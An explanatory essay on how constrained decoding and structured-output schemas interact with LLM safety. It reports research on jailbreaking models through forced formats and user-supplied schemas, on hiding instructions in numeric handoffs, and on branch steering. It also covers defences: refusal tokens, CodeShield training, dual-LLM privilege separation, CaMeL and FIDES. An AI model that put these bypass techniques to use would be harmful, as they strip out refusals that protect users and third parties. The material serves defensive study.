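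Suppose a customer's parcel has disappeared, and the customer asks the support assistant which of the company's three drivers stole it. The assistant has no evidence, so a well-trained model would decline to accuse anyone. But the company requires answers to questions about drivers to be records such as `{"driver":"A"}`, and the only permitted values are A, B and C.

Say the model would start with a refusal 95% of the time and with the record 5% of the time. The mask permits only the opening brace, so the model now starts the record every time. The next few characters are fixed too. When the model reaches the value, it picks a driver in the same proportions as in the rare cases where it would have answered anyway, here 60%, 30% and 10%. The company could add "declined" as a fourth value, with results that depend on the prompt:

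| Output | No constraint | Only A, B or C permitted | "declined" permitted but not explained | "declined" permitted and explained in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in prose | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "declined" | 0% | 0% | 20% | 90% |
| Driver A | 3% | 60% | 48% | 6% |
| Driver B | 1.5% | 30% | 24% | 3% |
| Driver C | 0.5% | 10% | 8% | 1% |

The last two columns differ because the mask does not transfer probability from one way of refusing to another. "Declined" gets only the probability the model gives that word at that point in the record, which may be low if nobody has told the model about the option. OpenAI warns that a model always tries to follow the schema and may make things up if the input is unrelated to the schema. It advises developers to state in the prompt what the model should return in such cases, for example empty values or a particular sentence.

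The methods that correct the distortion caused by masking would not help, because they restore the relative probabilities of the valid outputs, which are already right in the second column, at 6 to 3 to 1. Retrying until the model writes a valid record would also eventually produce an accusation. It would take 20 attempts on average, though the repeated refusals might lead the developer to reconsider the question.

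Code formats have the same effect, since an apology in English is not a valid program. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (Zhang, Lu and Li, 2026) argues that safety training teaches models to refuse almost exclusively in natural language. A model that has to write code therefore has no trained safe behaviour to fall back on. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, and these are usually the tokens that a format fixes.

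The harm from losing a refusal depends on what the format lets the model write. If the model can only choose among the three queue names, the worst result is a misfiled email. The driver format can produce a false accusation, and a format that allows a long text field or a whole program can contain everything the model would otherwise have withheld.

### How providers signal a refusal

The large providers let a model refuse outside the schema. When OpenAI launched structured outputs in 2024, it introduced a separate `refusal` value that responses can include, and a program should check for it before looking for a record. If a filter stops the model partway because of restricted content, the response gives "content_filter" as the reason, and the JSON may be incomplete.

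In Anthropic's API, a refusal message takes precedence over the schema, and the response has the stop reason "refusal". According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response also names a policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio", where one applies. A refusal can arrive before any output or in the middle of a record, and the program should discard any partial output. Legitimate work can trigger refusals in most of these areas, so developers can have refused requests sent to another model automatically.

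Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* lists the equivalent codes for Gemini. One of them, BLOCKLIST, means that the output contained a term from a configured deny-list.

| Provider | Signal | What the program receives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | `refusal` value, or "content_filter" as the finish reason | a refusal that may not fit the schema, or a partial record |
| Anthropic | stop reason "refusal" | a refusal message, a partial record or nothing |
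| Google Cloud | finish reasons such as SAFETY and PROHIBITED_CONTENT, and block reasons for prompts, such as JAILBREAK | possibly no content |

A program can easily overlook these signals. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* notes that a refusal arrives with the same status code as a successful answer, so monitoring that only counts errors will miss it. The stop reason also covers only refusals by classifiers that watch the output. If the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. If that text is in a record's reply field, the company's software could process it like any other reply.

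All of these channels depend on the provider's servers. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer controls the decoder and can apply any mask, so the model's training is the only protection left.

### Who writes the schema

When the company sets the format for filing emails, customers cannot add a field or remove the option to decline. The company may forget to include that option, as in the driver example, but it can add it once for everyone.

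If customers can supply the schema, it no longer restricts them, and they have a second way to influence the model. The model can read the names, descriptions and permitted values in a schema. Anthropic, for example, automatically adds a system prompt that explains the expected format, and OpenAI recommends clear names and descriptions because they improve the results. A customer could therefore put a request for a comparison with Zaf in a field description as easily as in a message, and a filter that checks only messages would miss it. The customer can also leave out every value that would let the model decline.

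Three groups have measured how often models comply with harmful requests under forced formats:

- Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, found that the average share of harmful English requests that 14 models answered in usable detail rose from 5.0% with open questions to 51.7% with a multiple-choice format that had no option to decline.
- With schemas supplied by the user, Zhang, Li and colleagues report success rates of 94.3% to 99.5% on four leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.
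- Forcing the output into a code format raised the success rate of requests for malicious code from 55% to 82% on five open models and from 22% to 67% on five models offered through an API, according to Zhang, Lu and Li.

In the first study, only the prompt set the format, so the models could still have refused. GPT-5 complied with at most 4.3% of the questions that people had written, but with as many as 83% of those that another copy of GPT-5 had written. In the third study, the rates include programs that only partly did what the request asked. If we count only code that did what was asked, the rate for the API models rose from 11% to 37%.

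The models in these tests are no longer the newest, and providers may have added protections. But Zhang, Li and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about the problem in early 2025, and GPT-5, released later that year, was still vulnerable.

### Auditing schemas together with prompts

A provider or company that accepts schemas from users can check them with the same classifiers it uses for prompts. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this with three guards against a simple attack and a disguised one. The table shows the share of attacks that each guard detected:

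| Attack | What the guard read | Llama Guard | A moderation service | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | schema | 98% | 90% | 100% |
| Disguised | schema | 2% | 0% | 8% |
| Disguised | schema and prompt | 29% | 0.2% | 24% |
| Disguised, over several requests | schema and prompt of each request | 2% | 0% | 5% |

Checking the schema alone cut the average success rate of simple attacks from 95.8% to 7.9%. For the disguised attack, reading the prompt together with the schema raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 8% to 24%. A guard therefore needs to check everything the model receives, including earlier requests in the same conversation. Zhang, Li and colleagues consider this impractical because the guard would have to reread long histories at every turn. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably detect more attacks.

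They also suggest warning signs that take less compute to check, such as an unusual amount of fixed text in a schema or a schema that does not match the topic of the prompt. These tests would flag some honest users too. A classifier that checks the finished output works whether the request came through the prompt or the schema, but such classifiers have trouble with encoded text.

Many companies can avoid the problem by not accepting schemas from customers. If customers need a choice of formats, the company can write several itself and let each customer pick one by name. It can then check in advance that every format on this allow-list includes a way to decline.

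### Reserving a way to decline

Chen and colleagues found that adding an explicit option to refuse, or a safety instruction before the question, often brought the rate of harmful answers close to zero in several of the more capable models. The effect varied between models, so developers should test it on the model they use.

The position of the option matters because a model writes from left to right. If a field that says whether the model has declined comes after the driver's name, the model has already accused someone by the time it reaches the field. The company could put it first and use this pattern:

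`\{"status":("declined","driver":null|"answered","driver":"[ABC]")\}`

After "declined", the automaton permits only `null`, JSON's empty value, so a record marked "declined" cannot also contain an accusation against a driver. How a developer can write this schema depends on the provider. OpenAI requires every field and outputs them in schema order, but allows a field to be `null`. It does not allow a choice between two kinds of record at the top level, so the developer has to put that choice inside a field. Anthropic outputs required fields before optional ones, so the developer must make the status field required for it to come first.

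A program can check whether a format includes the standard way to decline. It combines the format's automaton with one for the company's "declined" records and searches for a string that both accept. If no such string exists, the format does not allow a "declined" record, and the program can reject the schema or add the option. This check does not show whether the model understands the option or whether some other value in the schema would work as a refusal.

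A provider can also build the option to refuse into the decoder, where no schema can remove it. Zhang, Li and colleagues propose refusal tokens that the mask never blocks. The automaton gains one accepting state, with an edge to it from every other state labelled with the refusal token. Every finished output is then either a valid record or one that breaks off with a refusal. If the model has learned to use the token where it would otherwise write an apology, it again declines the question about the drivers 95% of the time. It can also stop in the middle of a record, for example if it detects a problem only after writing the first few fields.

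The program that receives the output has to recognise the token, just as it already has to check for a stop reason. Users cannot change this part of the decoder on a provider's servers, but they can with an open model, so the developer of an open model has to make it safe even when it can only produce the requested format.

### Training a model to stay safe inside a format

Zhang, Lu and Li propose such a method for code, called CodeShield. It teaches a model to write harmless code unrelated to the request when it cannot refuse a malicious one. They call this honeypot code.

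If a model answers malicious requests with harmless code instead of a refusal, that code has to vary, or a grammar can exclude it. In tests, GPT-5 often responded to a forced code format with the same harmless statement. Once the grammar excluded that statement, the success rate of malicious requests on one benchmark rose from 55% to 70%. If a model can write thousands of different harmless programs, a grammar that excludes them all would also exclude much of the code a malicious program needs.

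CodeShield trains on 2,000 malicious requests, each paired with a refusal in English, five harmless snippets drawn at random from a large collection of code, and a harmful program. Each snippet gives two comparisons, in which the model should prefer the refusal to the snippet and the snippet to the harmful program. This makes 20,000 comparisons in total.

The training method is direct preference optimisation, a common way to train models on pairs of better and worse answers. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, it minimises

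loss = −log σ( β · log[p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)] − β · log[p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)] )

Here p is the probability under the model being trained, p₀ the probability under the original model, β a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start, p equals p₀ and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β at 0.1, if training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.63.

The model does not need to know whether a mask is active. Without a mask, refusals are by far the most likely response. With a mask, they disappear, and the result depends on the balance between the two kinds of code. Invented numbers show why ordinary training on refusals may not be enough:

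| Training | Refusal | Harmless code | Harmful code | Harmful share if only code is permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95% | 0.5% | 4.5% | 90% |
| More training on refusals | 99% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 90% |
| CodeShield | 99% | 0.98% | 0.02% | 2% |

More training on refusals makes harmful code five times rarer in free output, but does nothing for the forced format because harmless code has become rarer too. The measured results show a similar pattern. These are the average success rates of malicious requests on two benchmarks with 502 requests in total:

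| Model | Output | Original | Training on refusals | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | free | 28% | 5% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | code only | 83% | 77% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | free | 72% | 34% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | code only | 84% | 46% | 6% |
| LLaMA3-8B | free | 54% | 10% | 5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | code only | 67% | 47% | 8% |

A language model classified the responses as harmful or not. Its labels matched those of human reviewers on 87% of a sample of 100, so small differences in the table are unreliable, but the difference between 77% and 6% is far too large to come from labeling errors.

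Zhang, Lu and Li also tried a stronger test, in which another model had up to ten rounds to revise the grammar and rule out the safe behaviour it observed. Success rates on the individual benchmarks then ranged from 4% to 13%, compared with 3% to 10% for the standard grammar. The test may understate the risk because they counted only the last round's response, while a real attacker would keep a harmful program from any round.

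To limit the loss of ordinary programming ability, the training also included 40,000 normal coding tasks. On two programming benchmarks, the average share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 68.6% to 66.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and rose from 49.3% to 51.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. For LLaMA3-8B, it fell from 53.7% to 46.9%, compared with 45.2% after training on refusals alone.

If the model mistakes an honest request for a malicious one and responds with honeypot code, the user gets a working program that does something else, with no explanation. Similarly, the support assistant would return a random queue name, which the ticketing program would accept as valid. An explicit "declined" is therefore better where the company controls the format. The results cover only small open models and code, and other formats leave less room for variety. If a format permits only three values and all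 three are harmful, the model has no harmless alternative.

Circuit breakers, a different kind of training, disrupt the model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content, whatever the format. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this training on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The success rate of their simple schema attack fell from 84% to 32%, and the model still followed ordinary schemas about as well as before. But the attack succeeded 78% of the time when it was combined with a jailbreak in the prompt. A model trained this way would normally break off its answer, but it has to keep writing if the format does not permit the end-of-text token yet.

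### Effects on answer quality

A forced format can also affect answers to harmless questions. *The Hidden Cost of Structure* (Schall and de Melo, 2025) compared constrained and unconstrained output across 11 models. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, often gave more precise answers when constrained. Models further trained to follow instructions often did worse on tasks that required writing text when constrained, but about as well on classification.

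They attribute the losses to the constraint pushing models away from their usual phrasing and towards structured text to which the models assigned lower probability. Adding examples to the prompt helped constrained models more than unconstrained ones. For the support assistant, this suggests that the format is unlikely to harm the choice of a queue, but the company should include a few sample records in the prompt and test whether written replies get worse.

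Letting the model reason freely before the constrained answer should reduce the loss, much as an unconstrained draft reduces the distortion caused by masking. How much it helps is uncertain and probably depends on the task. It should help most with problems that take several steps and only a little with a simple choice of queue.

Developers can let the model reason inside or outside the format. In one OpenAI example, the schema for a mathematics tutor puts a list of steps before the final answer, so the model writes the steps first, but they still have to fit the schema. Anthropic's schemas do not apply to the model's separate thinking. Anthropic warns that a JSON field asking for the model's reasoning can trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

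Letting the model reason freely before it answers does not allow it to refuse if the answer format has no option for refusal. The model might write that it has no evidence against any of the drivers, but if the format permits only A, B and C, it still has to name one.

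## Narrow formats as a barrier between untrusted text and programs

The driver format does harm because someone reads the answer and believes it. The case for restricting formats is much stronger when a program processes the output. For example, a prompt injection against the assistant that files emails can at most put an email in the wrong queue.

Look-alike letters, JSON escapes and ranking help an attacker only if something later turns the text back into the forbidden message. The ticketing program responds to each queue name in one fixed way and doesn't decode the name into anything else. The company can therefore list everything the output might cause before the first email arrives. Even an attacker who controls the model completely can cause only what is on that list.

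### Willison's two models

Most assistants have to do more than sort. An assistant may read untrusted emails and also be able to send messages or delete files. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing such an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, carries data between them.

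If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the design works like this:

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model, which asks for the email.
2. The controller fetches the email, stores it as `$VAR1` and tells the privileged model only this name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
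4. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

The privileged model, which has the tools, never reads the email or the summary, so an instruction in either cannot reach it. Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

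The controller could enforce this check without constrained decoding by letting the quarantined model write freely and discarding every answer that is not on the list. A token mask saves retries, but the security comes from accepting only listed values. The controller must also discard refusals and error messages that arrive outside the schema, because they may contain free text from a model that the attacker controls.

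Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model defeats it. It also doesn't stop the quarantined model from writing a summary that persuades the user to copy encoded private data into the attacker's website.

### Passing on numbers and fixed choices

Hiding all untrusted text from the privileged model rules out many tasks. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data independent if one sequence of actions solves it whatever the data contain. Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data independent, but creating a calendar event if one of those emails asks for a meeting is not, because the privileged model has to know whether one does.

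Type-directed privilege separation turns Willison's exception into a general method for such tasks. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let the quarantined model pass on four types of data:

| Type | Permitted values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integer | whole numbers | a score from 0 to 10 |
| Float | decimal numbers | a price |
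| Boolean | true or false | whether an email asks for a meeting |
| Fixed choice | strings that the developer has approved in advance | a queue name |

The quarantined model can combine several values in a record or a short list. Jacob and colleagues call the result a handoff and enforce its schema with providers' structured outputs. Free text can be passed only in variables that the privileged model cannot read. In the other direction, the quarantined model may receive anything, since it cannot act.

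The schema should include a way to report failure. In *SPA* (2026), a design of this kind, the quarantined model has no tools and no memory of the plan, and must answer in a given schema. It is instructed to use an explicit failure value if the schema has one. Without such a value, it would have to make up an answer when it fails, like the assistant that can only name one of three drivers.

### The shopping agent step by step

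Jacob and colleagues built their first agent for WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. The user describes a product and the agent has to find and buy it. An ordinary agent reads customer reviews along with the rest of the product page, so anyone who can post a review can give it instructions. The protected agent handles reviews separately:

1. A model turns the user's request into a search query, and the privileged model opens a product page from the results.
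2. The quarantined model reads each review and returns two integers from 0 to 10. One measures how strongly the review supports the product, and the other how relevant the review is to it.
3. The agent computes the median of each score and counts the reviews.
4. The privileged model sees the two medians, the count and the rest of the page. It then buys the product, looks at another one or searches again.

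The median limits the influence of a single review. Suppose five honest reviews have support scores of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 9, and an attacker adds one that scores 0. The median falls from 8 to 7.5, while the average falls from 7.8 to 6.5. But six such reviews would bring the median to 0.

The protection covers only the reviews. The privileged model still reads the product description as ordinary text, and on many shopping sites the seller writes it. A store that does not trust its sellers would have to pass descriptions through the quarantined model too.

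### Results from three agents

Jacob and colleagues tested two more agents, one that arranges meetings by email and one that fixes bugs in software. They compared each with an unprotected version:

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected | Attacks that succeeded, unprotected | Attacks that succeeded, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
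| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping test used 500 requests, so the protected agent completed three more than the unprotected one, which is no real difference. The attack was a line at the end of one review telling the agent to leave the page. The attack counted as successful if, in three of five runs, the agent visited the product it would normally have chosen and then picked another.

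The calendar agent exchanges emails with another person until they agree on a meeting time. In the protected version, the quarantined model reads these emails and returns a list of suggested times, each chosen from a fixed set of one-hour slots. The privileged model compares the list with the user's calendar and either proposes other times or adds the meeting. In the attack, the other person asked for the user's calendar, including the private descriptions of events. The unprotected agent sent private details in 63 of 100 email exchanges. The protected agent sent none, because its privileged model never received the request.

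Bug reports are much harder to reduce to fixed values. The quarantined model chooses one of 52 bug categories and one of three difficulty levels, and lists suspicious parts of the code. For each part, it gives the file's number, the first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as "likely to contain the bug". A planner that sees only this handoff and a clean copy of the code writes three repair plans. A quarantined judge, which has read the bug report, picks the best plan but returns only its number. The privileged model then repairs the code using the plan and the handoff.

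The protected agent fixed 81 of 180 bugs, compared with 123 for the unprotected one. Jacob and colleagues say it fixed fewer because the handoff cannot express the explanations in bug reports, which often matter for the repair. They also needed a lot of trial and error to find a suitable schema.

The zeros in the last column follow from the design, so the tests mainly confirm that the software implements it correctly. The injected instructions were for actions that no handoff can express, such as creating an extra file. None were for the quarantined model to return misleading scores or line numbers, and Jacob and colleagues exclude such attacks from the scope of their defense.

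### Can a number carry an instruction?

Jacob and colleagues argue that integers are safe because an instruction requires text. This is true of small integers. Two scores from 0 to 10 have 121 possible combinations, so by the capacity formula they carry less than 7 bits. The medians can also fall halfway between two scores, which raises the total to 441 combinations, or just under 9 bits. The privileged model receives only these two medians and the count, however many reviews an attacker posts.

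An integer of unlimited size can carry any text. In ASCII, the four letters of ACME are the numbers 65, 67, 77 and 69. Written one after another as bytes, they form the single integer 1,094,929,733. A list of small integers works just as well, and a language model would probably recognise 65, 67, 77, 69 as letters more easily than the single integer. Jacob and colleagues therefore cap lists at a small length to prevent what they call decoding attacks.

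The size of the cap matters. Suppose a project has 2,000 files of 1,000 lines each. Each suspicious part of the code in the list then carries about 33 bits: 11 for the file, 19 for the two line numbers and 3 for the role. Ten parts could encode about 70 letters and spaces, enough for a short instruction.

For such an attack to work, the privileged model would have to recognise the code, decode it and follow the instructions in it. A user who wants a coded answer can explain the code in the prompt, but someone who writes a bug report cannot explain it to the privileged model, because the explanation would have to pass through the same handoff. That person is therefore limited to codes that a model might recognise without explanation, such as ASCII. An ordinary program in place of the privileged model would not decode even those unless it had been written to do so.

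The developer can remove most of the remaining risk by limiting every number to the range the task needs. For example, the pattern `(10|[0-9])` limits a score to whole numbers from 0 to 10. For line numbers, the controller can check that the file exists and is long enough to contain the line. Decimal numbers also need a limit on their digits, since a price with 100 decimal places can hide text as easily as a large integer can.

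Fixed choices are safe only if the attacker cannot add to them. The bug-fixing agent replaces each file number with the file's path before the privileged model reads the handoff. If outsiders could add files to the project, they could put an instruction in a file name and get the quarantined model to select that file.

### Valid values that mislead

An attacker who cannot send instructions can still send false information in the permitted format. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe an agent that searches a folder for invoices and emails them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether that file is an invoice. A malicious file can make the model reading it answer "yes", but it cannot affect the answers about other files or change the recipient.

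They point out that the attacker could have achieved the same result by putting a real invoice in the folder. The same reasoning applies to the support assistant. A customer who wants an email in the returns queue can hide an instruction in it, but falsely claiming that the parcel is on its way back would work almost as well.

In other cases an injection achieves more than a lie could. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider an assistant that screens job applications and extracts facts such as years of experience. An applicant whose résumé lists only two years could hide an instruction in it to report 20. A recruiter who saw the extracted number without reading the résumé would miss the discrepancy. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest showing where in the résumé each value came from, so that the recruiter can check it.

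False information can also lead an agent to do serious damage without any hidden instruction. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find and follow a program's installation guide. If the agent finds a fake guide, it may install the attacker's software while doing what the user asked. The paper's system therefore adds checks where untrusted data would affect a sensitive operation.

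Free text can reach the privileged model even if it is first stored in a variable that the model cannot open. The calendar agent copies a meeting description from the other person's emails into the user's calendar. If the privileged model reads that calendar when it arranges the next meeting, it reads the attacker's text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues avoid this in a similar booking assistant by hiding event descriptions when the agent looks for free times.

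### Fixed lists of actions

Sometimes the model needs to make only one choice. In what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the action-selector pattern, a model translates a request into one of several prepared actions and never receives the results. For example, a customer service assistant might be able to send a link to the latest order or direct the customer to the page for changing a password. Text in the order cannot influence the model because the model never reads it. However, developers have to think of every useful action in advance, since the assistant cannot handle anything else.

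A more flexible agent writes a plan before it reads any untrusted data. For the request "send today's schedule to my boss", the plan is to read the calendar and then email the result to the boss's address. An instruction in a calendar entry cannot add a step or change the address, though it can change the text of the email.

The plan can also include branches, and a Boolean determines which one the agent takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, used this approach for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. These agents have to prepare for many situations, so their plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with 4 for agents that use ordinary software tools. The computer-use agents kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models reach without this protection.

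Foerster and colleagues also showed that an attacker can exploit the branches, which they call branch steering. They placed a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it because its plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices. A Boolean carries only 1 bit, but if "true" makes a company's program release a payment, that bit is enough to steal the money. Developers therefore have to examine the consequences of each permitted value as well as the number of values.

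### Tracking where data came from

Willison's original design has another gap when a plan uses a value from untrusted text. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, and the privileged model uses it without seeing it. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead. The document then goes to the attacker, even though the address is valid and the plan is unchanged.

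CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, addresses this by tracking where each value came from. The privileged model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs it (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). The interpreter labels every value with its sources and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before sending the document, the interpreter checks the address's label. If the address came from an untrusted source, the interpreter can block the email or ask the user to approve it.

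This kind of tracking is called information-flow control. Costa and colleagues built a similar system, FIDES, and included the output format in the labels. They rank types by how much information they can carry, with Booleans lowest, then fixed choices, then free text. A company can then allow an untrusted Boolean to affect an important action but not an untrusted string. For the task of creating an event if an email asks for a meeting, FIDES works as follows:

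1. It stores the emails in variables and labels them untrusted.
2. A quarantined model reads the emails and returns a Boolean that says whether one of them asks for a meeting.
3. The planner opens the Boolean. Its label is still untrusted, but the policy permits this because the emails can influence the planner by only 1 bit.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a variable.
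5. The planner creates the event from this variable without reading it.

An attacker can still cause a false event with details they choose. A stricter policy would require the details to come from a trusted source too, but then the agent could not do the task without asking the user.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Without policies, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies, none succeeded against either, but the ordinary agent completed only 42% of tasks, down from 84%, averaged over the four areas. FIDES completed 50% with policies. These tests do not show how much the ranking of types contributes, because they did not use constrained decoding, which most of the tasks did not need.

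The tracking itself can also fail. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that CaMeL could miss information revealed when a plan skips a step. In their example, a plan sets the variable `rich` to true, then changes it to false unless the user's bank balance is above a threshold. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when a step changes the variable. If the balance is high, the plan skips that step, so `rich` keeps its public label even though its value now reveals that the balance is high. A second leak came from the loop that restarts a failed plan. Each attempt can reveal one bit, whether the policy blocked it, and the loop can repeat until it has revealed the whole secret. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, inherits the first fault.

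Garby and colleagues designed a programming language that rules out such leaks, with computer-checked proofs. Some tasks require its agents to act on untrusted data, so they need a way to make exceptions, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls endorsement. Endorsing one of n fixed values lets an attacker influence the agent by at most log₂ n bits. This limit doesn't help with a bank account number in an invoice, which can take far too many values. A company that pays only known suppliers could restrict the choice to account numbers on its own list.

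Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, where it completed 67% without its policies and 38% with them. Their own agent completed 75% with its protections on, although 16 tasks are too few for a precise comparison. In 1,296 runs under attack, across three models, the attacker succeeded twice. Both times, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Blocking every payment based on a file would have stopped these attacks, but it would also have blocked the same request when nobody had tampered with the file.

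### When a person wants the forbidden content

All of these designs assume that the attacker writes some of the input and that a program or another model receives the output. In a jailbreak, the user writes the prompt and also reads the answer. This changes what the same format can prevent:

| | A program reads two scores from 0 to 10 | A person who wants forbidden content reads them |
|---|---|---|
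| Who decides what the scores mean | the developer, in advance | the person, in the prompt |
| Effect of one answer | one of 121 inputs to a fixed rule | at least 6 usable bits |
| Effect of many answers | the same rule runs many times | the bits add up to a text |

With 6 bits per answer, a text of 1,000 characters takes 1,334 answers. The person must get the model to cooperate, but the format does not prevent the transfer. For the shopping agent, 1,334 reviews produce only medians and a count.

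A fixed list of replies is still useful when customers read the output. If staff have approved each of eight replies, no customer can make the assistant explicitly insult the company or praise a competitor. A patient customer could still use the replies as a code, but a screenshot of an approved reply would not embarrass anyone.

Some systems fall between the two cases because the attacker can see what the program does. The calendar agent, for example, sends its emails to the person who may be attacking it. This person cannot ask for event descriptions, but can suggest one time after another and learn from the replies when the user is free. Any assistant that arranges meetings reveals some of the user's availability. An attack counted as successful in the test only if private text from the calendar appeared in an email, so the 0% success rate does not cover leaks of availability.

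A developer can also limit the information available to the model. In the shopping agent, the quarantined model receives a review and no private data, so its scores could not reveal the user's address under any encoding. But the developer cannot remove what the model learned in training, which is often what a person attempting a jailbreak wants.
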